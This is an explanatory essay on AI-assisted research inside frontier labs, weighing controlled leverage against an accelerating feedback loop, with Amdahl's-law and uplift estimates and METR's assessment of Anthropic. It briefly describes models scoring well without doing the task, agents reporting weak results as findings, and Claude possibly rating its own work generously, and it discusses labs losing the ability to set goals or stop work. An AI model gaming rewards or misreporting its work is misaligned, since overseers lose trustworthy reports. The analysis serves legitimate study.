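# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI labs: how to tell controlled leverage from an accelerating feedback loop

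## What AI does inside the labs, and the two readings of it

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. In the strict sense, the AI does this without people. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history. It became a practical subject in 2025 and 2026, when frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, began to hand much of their own research and engineering to models they had already built. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published accounts of how they do this.

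*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes two readings of AI's work inside the labs. Some observers expect fully automated research, with a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control. Others see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already had. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of what the work consists of.

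### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and training is the search for values that make the network useful. Labs can't predict from theory which training recipe will work best, so they experiment. RAND pointed out early on, in *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024), that this experimentation suits AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run code and carry out tasks with many steps. Much of the work in an experiment is easy to specify, and its result is easy to measure.

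Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering (code, computing infrastructure, supervision of training runs) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, picking the next idea). According to Anthropic, Claude can work out how to reach an engineering goal that a person sets, and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled researcher, but is still much worse than people at choosing the goals.

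The work begins with data. Engineers gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. Some of the material is now synthetic, meaning an existing model wrote it. An agent can write the filters and produce synthetic examples in bulk, but people decide what the new model should learn from them.

Pretraining then runs the network over trillions of words. At each point the network predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. A full run occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, so researchers try ideas on small models and carry only a few over to the big one. Agents are strong at the small-model work. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks.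 Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic concedes that the multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are little guide to speedups in real training runs. People still choose the design of the large run and decide whether to pay for it.

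Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Reinforcement learning then makes it good at tasks. The model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from a variant with "verifiable rewards", in which a program does the scoring because the answer is clearly right or wrong. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that because code is verifiable, this method trains a skill that labs badly want to automate, but that strength at such tasks does not imply strength at everything else needed to build a successor. Agents can write practice tasks and scoring programs and monitor the training runs, but people choose which abilities to train and have to notice when a model has found a way to score well without doing the task.

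Staff also test each version of a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and try to explain odd results. An agent can run the tests and look for faults. Deciding what to investigate next is harder, and Anthropic has tried to measure how well models do it. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher, working with Claude on a question such as why a model had scored badly, took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the person proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But these were moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. On 127 others, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

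The infrastructure underneath consists of the chips, the software that assigns jobs to them, and the code for everything above. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the live problem with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. People review what the agents write with help from an automated reviewer, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

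Agents have also taken on whole projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

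Salvaggio describes a trial from the summer of 2026 with less favorable results. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had human researchers grade the work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had clearly failed. Only one of the two trials had a rubric, which may explain much of the difference.

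The work left to people is therefore mostly choice and judgement. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people at OpenAI set research priorities, judge which results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any research area the company measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and reached a similar view of the most important training stages.

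### What the term has meant

The mathematician Irving John Good set out the original argument in 1965. Suppose a machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". His writing from 2007 and 2008 starts with a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. He argued that this self-improvement would most likely either stall or accelerate sharply, since anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

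The term's meaning has since changed considerably. Good began with a machine already beyond any human, whereas the systems at work in the labs still need someone to choose the problem. Yudkowsky had in mind one program editing itself, whereas many copies of Claude write code and run experiments, which the company uses to train a separate model with its own weights. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, and the best answer for now is probably the whole lab, including its staff and data centres.

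The companies also don't share a definition of recursive self-improvement. Some count any contribution from AI to improving a model, and others reserve the term for fully autonomous work, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic uses it strictly, to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. News coverage often includes speed in the definition too. Marketplace, for example, describes AI that "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". Recursive self-improvement has been under way for years by the loosest of these definitions but has never happened by the strictest, so the claim that it "has begun" means very little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

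### Controlled leverage or a feedback loop

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even humans do not qualify, since each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

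The controlled-leverage reading can be put most briefly in these terms. On this reading, nearly every important technology has been used to improve itself, and AI is doing so on a large scale, but people set the objectives and the capital available for computing limits the pace. Forbidding the practice would also take away a tool that labs use for monitoring agents, for security and for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend). Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in the labs' disclosures and almost none of the strong kind, partly because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

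People who see a feedback loop accept most of these facts but worry about where they lead. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the worry that if a lab can hand a large share of its coding and experiments to a model, the next model will arrive sooner and do more of the work, so its successor will arrive sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build another. The argument does not require full autonomy. Software is also easy to copy. Tom Davidson, of the research nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer, for *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A lab whose models matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive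 extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

One reply is that choosing the right problems matters most, and that people still do it. Anthropic answers that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the sort of work Claude does well. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each researcher steers far more work than before, and acceleration compounds. The compounding doesn't seem to follow, because more work per researcher makes progress faster, but its speed keeps rising only if each new model adds a further gain large enough to offset whatever gets harder.

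### Speed and control

The two readings can both be right because they largely answer different questions. Ball mostly asks whether people still make the decisions, while the loop argument is mostly about whether progress keeps speeding up by itself. The definition of weak recursion sets no limit on its speed, and Ball accepts that it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far.

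For the speed question, it also matters whether progress keeps accelerating. A lab that goes from one year of progress per year to two, and stays at two, has sped up only once. Runaway progress would look like the sequence 80,000 Hours imagines, in which two years of progress fit into one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Together, the two questions give four combinations.

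| | People choose the goals and can stop the work | People no longer choose the goals, or cannot stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Progress does not keep speeding up through its own gains | Code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot save developers time, and the saving stays about the same size | Agents plan and train each successor, but a fixed supply of chips keeps the pace level |
| Progress keeps speeding up through its own gains | Each model makes staff more productive at building the next, while people set directions and judge results | Good's intelligence explosion: machines design better machines faster than anyone can check them |

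The lower left cell resembles the scenario that Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading into. The two camps talk past each other most here, since one can truthfully say that people are in charge and the other that the process is compounding. The upper right cell gets little attention, perhaps because the word "explosion" has led most people to associate loss of control with speed. A lab could drift into that cell without any dramatic change in its results, by approving more and more work that its staff no longer understand.

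Speed and control affect each other. When agents produce code faster than people can read it, a lab has to slow down or read less of it. Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute told the Associated Press that AI works much more quickly than people do, so removing people can also raise the pace. But speed and control need separate evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the research AI performs separately from how well the company oversees its agents. A high AI share of the research doesn't establish how good that oversight is.

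The evidence is easiest to judge in a particular order, starting with the share of the work that AI does, which labs publish most readily. AI can do a large share and barely speed up research if the remaining human work is the bottleneck, so the speed of research needs separate evidence, as does the pace at which finished models improve. If models do improve faster, the cause might be AI, or it might be more chips, more staff or one good idea. Even a speed-up that AI caused may happen only once, so the next questions are whether it leads to further speed-ups and what could limit such a loop, such as scarce computing power. Who sets the goals and who can stop the work must be examined separately. Only then can one say which thresholds should oblige a lab to act, and on how much proof. Commercial incentives come last but affect every step, because the companies own most of the evidence. METR's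 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative was redacted at Anthropic's request.

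## From AI's share of the work to the speed of research

Labs mostly report how much of a given kind of work AI does. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

### What the labs count

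The 80% figure counts lines of code by who typed them. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review code rather than type it, so a line presumably counts as Claude's even when a person decided exactly what it should do.

The figure also doesn't measure how much less code people write. Anthropic reports that each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people each wrote 1.6 times as much code as before they had AI help (0.2 × 8). That's hard to believe, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%, or the count misses some of its lines. But the calculation shows that AI's share can reach 80% without anyone writing less code, if most of what the AI adds is extra.

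At least a reviewer accepted these lines, which is a real hurdle. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes it examined, all of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Merged code is therefore better evidence than a test score, provided that reviewers stay as strict as they were. Anthropic's reviewers may be less strict now that they have far more code to read.

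Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more relevant because it covers research as well as code. The company grades its research and development work by how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own work. If Claude rates itself too generously, the level would be inflated, and the trend could be too if newer models write more convincing records of what they did. An index with a cut-off can also jump when little has changed. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many projects in February, a modest improvement could have pushed a quarter of the total past the cut-off by August. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that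 Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six months of data is little to base that projection on, and labs probably hand over the easiest work first.

OpenAI reports a milestone rather than a percentage. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. (It has since rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for self-improvement under its own safety policy.) But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

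OpenAI also published how often its agents succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that agents are far weaker in practice than benchmarks suggest. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and he had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

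Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the task's specific area can be up to ten times faster. That can't explain all of it, because Naam puts the full gap between the benchmark trend and the companies' data at more than 30 times.

His data are good evidence against the idea that agents work alone for days at a time inside the labs, but weaker evidence about how much time agents save. An 80% success rate is a high bar for work that is easy to retry, and an agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be very useful if the researcher spots the failures quickly. Researchers also tend to give better models harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as agents saved more time.

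### An outside test of whole projects

The trial with unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio recounts was designed to test whether an agent can work on a research question alone and produce a useful answer, which these company figures don't show. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a shadow evaluation. The trial used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for computing, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would any other submission.

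Using the original authors as judges avoids some of the randomness of ordinary peer review. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Someone who has spent months on a question is also much harder to fool than a reviewer with only a few hours. But the authors knew an AI had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

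The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, even though the agents had needed no human help with the engineering. The agents began well, with proposals that closely resembled what the authors had done. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and wrote up the weak negative results as real findings.

They also had little sense of their resources. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left, even though neither paper met the agents' own bar for success. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the complaints that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and ended up with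 papers too long to submit.

Some of these failures look fixable with a better setup, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. They saw nearly all of the same failures. Two papers is still a tiny sample, and the group has not yet tested newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Work that Claude leads at Anthropic has a supervisor, but in the shadow evaluation Claude worked without one for six days. This difference may help explain how Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research in the same summer. A researcher who checked the project after ten hours and pointed out that the dataset was far too small might have saved it. If so, a few minutes of human judgement can make a large difference, and the pace of the whole project depends on how soon a person with that judgement is free to look.

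### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week on coding and 60% on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and working out what the results mean. AI then makes the coding ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. The coding shrinks from 40% of a week to 4%, so the same work now takes 64% of a week, and the researcher is 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster:

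speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. Even instant coding would make the researcher only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the week's work would take as long as before. If checking the AI's code takes up another 10% of the old week, the speedup drops from 1.56 times to 1.35. AI could still be writing every line in this example, so a lab full of such researchers could truthfully report that AI writes 100% of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic sees its code-review bottleneck as a textbook case of the law.

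However, the law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they usually don't. When code takes less time to write, a researcher might run five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard and running one. If the extra runs are a good substitute for the thinking, her research speeds up by more than a factor of 1.56. If they're mostly a waste, it speeds up by less, even though her code output looks far more impressive. The interpretation of Anthropic's numbers therefore depends heavily on whether extra code can substitute for other research work.

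### What researchers report and what trials find

One could also ask the researchers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who were using the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

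Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on the old job is possible only if everything AI doesn't speed up, including meetings, took less than a twelfth of the old week, or a little over three hours out of forty. That isn't believable for most research jobs. It seems more likely that people were counting work they would never have done without AI.

In a survey of people who program with AI, METR (2026) tried to separate "speed" from "value", meaning what the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. For example, Claude might build a dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken two weeks by hand. The gain in speed on that task is enormous, but the gain in value is small if nobody would have spent two weeks on the dashboard. When respondents are asked only "how much more productive are you?", each has to decide which gain to report.

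METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people judge such gains poorly.

That research includes a randomised trial from the first half of 2025, which let experienced open-source developers use AI on only a random selection of their tasks. They took about 20% longer when they used AI, but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date, because the models were much weaker then and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. The misjudgement is still instructive, but the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of only about one and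 a half, and an error of that size would reduce a reported 12 to 8.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) judged its data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

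These problems mostly lower the measured gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed developers up and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but it gives no reliable estimate of its size.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids refusals to work without AI by comparing two models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further) run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up in their work.

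The difference between the two models is large, and it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. But the task suits agents unusually well because it has a clear score and a quick test, and the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Outside the labs, AI has increased coding more than it has increased the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

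### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code probably implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

His simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else, with each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If coding took a share β of the time, code output rises by a factor *M*, and nothing else changes, then:

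uplift = *M*^β

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This model assumes that code can substitute moderately well for other research work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code can't replace other work at all, so extra code is useless without more of everything else. Amdahl's law describes this case. If coding takes half of the time, even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code worth writing, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. At high values of σ, code can easily replace other work.

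Surprisingly, Kwa finds that the estimated uplift barely depends on σ once σ is above about 0.5. If code is a poor substitute, with σ at 0.5, researchers would move their time away from coding, so code output could rise eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The uplift is then 2.75. If code is a good substitute, with σ at 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time on coding, so AI would need to make each hour only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.91. The two estimates are close because 8 happens to be near *e*² (about 7.4), the point at which a small change in σ makes no difference to the estimate.

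If AI speeds up throwaway scripts much more than the code behind an important training run, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The more serious doubts concern the eightfold figure itself. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 to adjust for this wordiness leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, and an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, while the newer models were not much wordier.

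Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some people may code too much with AI because they enjoy it. However, his model also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI makes researchers even 1.3 times as productive at the rest of their job, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

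β, the share of researchers' time that went to coding before AI, seems to matter more than Kwa's discussion of σ might suggest. His simplest model gives an uplift of 2.3 when β is 40%, as in the worked example above, and exactly 2 when β is one third, since 2 is the cube root of 8. So in that model, uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time, even if every new line is as good as the old ones. That's plausible for people who train models, but Anthropic could settle it with data on how its staff spent their time. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5.

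### From uplift to the pace of research

A lab whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done does not make progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a rough formula for this, which Kwa uses:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each term is a multiple of its value without AI. "Labour" means how fast each researcher works, not the number of researchers. The exponents reflect how much each input matters. For example, 10% more labour brings only about 5% more progress.

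Doubling the pace through labour alone requires labour^0.55 to equal 2, so labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. The same formula converts the other uplift estimates into a pace.

| Researcher uplift | Where the number comes from | Pace of progress with the same experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | The worked example, with coding ten times faster | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
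| 3.5 | What a doubling of the pace requires | 2.0 |
| 4 | Median in Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026 | 2.1 |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls of October 2026 | 3.9 |

The formula is a judgement about how research works, and nobody has measured its exponents precisely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt himself estimated that a 4-fold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast, whereas the formula alone gives 2.1. He didn't believe the uplift was that large. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

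A true 12-fold uplift would imply 3.9 times the earlier pace, which is more than METR found. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reports. Even if AI caused all of the speedup, doubling the pace would require an uplift of only about 3.5, and tripling it would require about 7.4. Timing may explain some of the mismatch, since the polls asked about the newest model, while the models METR measured came partly from earlier work with weaker assistants. But most of the mismatch is probably due to exaggeration in the polls. METR calls the self-reports "challenging to interpret", in a passage thezvi quotes, but finds them consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

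The formula also helps explain why Anthropic and Kwa seem to disagree. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). An uplift of 2.5 gives a pace of about 1.7, so both can be right. By August, Anthropic had also become less sure of its own judgement, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement in the models. In November its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post responding to METR's findings, that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

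## Measuring whether models are improving faster

Uplift estimates are based on how much AI helps researchers, and from that we can calculate how much faster progress should be. Another approach is to measure the models a lab produces. If the lab has sped up, its models should be improving faster, whatever its staff believe about their own productivity.

Testing whether models are improving faster requires a score and a date for each model, and a statistical test of whether the trend has changed. All three involve choices, and some reasonable choices give very different answers.

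### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark can rarely measure progress for more than a couple of years, because models soon go from failing almost all of it to passing almost all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in the index. Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method but adds non-public benchmarks, according to thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*.

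The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a sharpness *s*, and assumes that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 150 and sharpness 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. Models far above 170 would all score near 100%, so only harder benchmarks could separate them. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks of different difficulty, the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark is informative about both.

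The order of the models on such an index is fairly reliable. The distances between them are less certain, because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. This matters most for the strongest models, because only a few hard benchmarks still separate them. If those benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than estimated, the newest models have improved less than their scores suggest, and some of an apparent acceleration is an artifact of the scale. The method also doesn't ensure that a step from 150 to 160 is as useful, or as hard to achieve, as a step from 130 to 140.

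### Testing for a change of pace

Suppose a lab's best score rises by *b* points a year until some date and by *c* points a year afterwards. The speed-up is then *c*/*b*. A statistician can test for it by checking whether this bent line fits the data better than a straight one. She should also try a line that jumps up once but keeps the same slope, since a lab might make a single leap and then continue at its old pace.

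A single surprising model can't show whether a lab's pace of improvement has increased or the lab has made a one-off jump, however good the statistics are. Suppose a lab has been gaining 12 points a year, and six months after its last model it produces one that scores 12 points higher instead of the expected 6. The pace may have doubled, or the lab may have made a one-off jump of 6 points. The next model, six months later, will be 12 points above the old trend line if the pace has doubled, but only 6 points above it if there was a one-off jump.

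Claude Mythos Preview was a surprising model of this kind in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the size of the speed-up depended on where the new trend began: 1.86 times the old pace starting from Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times starting from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos, so the second figure comes from dividing one very good result by a very short time.

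The choice of dates can matter just as much. Todd read Anthropic's index as showing about six months of progress in two months, or in three if one uses the date when Mythos would be fully released. That one-month difference changes the estimated speedup from about threefold to about twofold.

For longer series, comparing how well different curves predict unseen data is a better test than comparing how closely they fit, since a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four capability measures, using several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

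Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to 2024. The best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April, and growth on METR's time-horizon benchmark sped up by 40% in October. AI was doing far less of the research then than it does now, so a faster trend can evidently begin without a feedback loop. A more recent question is whether progress sped up again in late 2025.

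### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and was published on 5 November. METR examined whether the capabilities of Anthropic's internal models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

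Anthropic let METR see a great deal. By the summary that thezvi quotes, the data included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of improvements in training efficiency
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents
- documents on research that AI had done autonomously

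METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The scope, agreed in advance, was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR needed their help to interpret the data, but this also meant that some of its evidence was selected or interpreted by the people it was assessing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on test results that Anthropic already had.

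Much of the assessment's value comes from those unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. There was also a model from 2022 that the company never released.

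METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it, as Brinsa explains. The access date is probably a better measure of progress even for public models, because a release also depends on safety checks, computing capacity and commercial timing. If every model reaches the public three months after staff get it, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one and runs three months late. But if the delay grows to six months, outsiders see a slowdown that didn't happen inside the lab.

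METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public. Anthropic took out most of the strongest evidence, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on missing evidence. It also published a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Full access to the evidence would still have left some questions open. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into one picture.

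### How much faster

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In other words, Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 (Chan and Huamani). This result comes with three ranges that are easy to confuse.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Range | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, from METR's main fit to AECI | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
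| The same analysis under other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 | Uncertainty about the scale itself |
| About 2, METR's overall judgement | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | Everything METR saw, including the redacted evidence |

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or the possibility that the scale is uneven, so it doesn't by itself rule out a small speed-up. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the published benchmark scores alone can't exclude a speed-up of only 10%.

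Other choices affected the estimate much less. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks and without certain models, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version gave a figure of around two. It would take a fairly unlucky combination of errors to produce these results without any real acceleration, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

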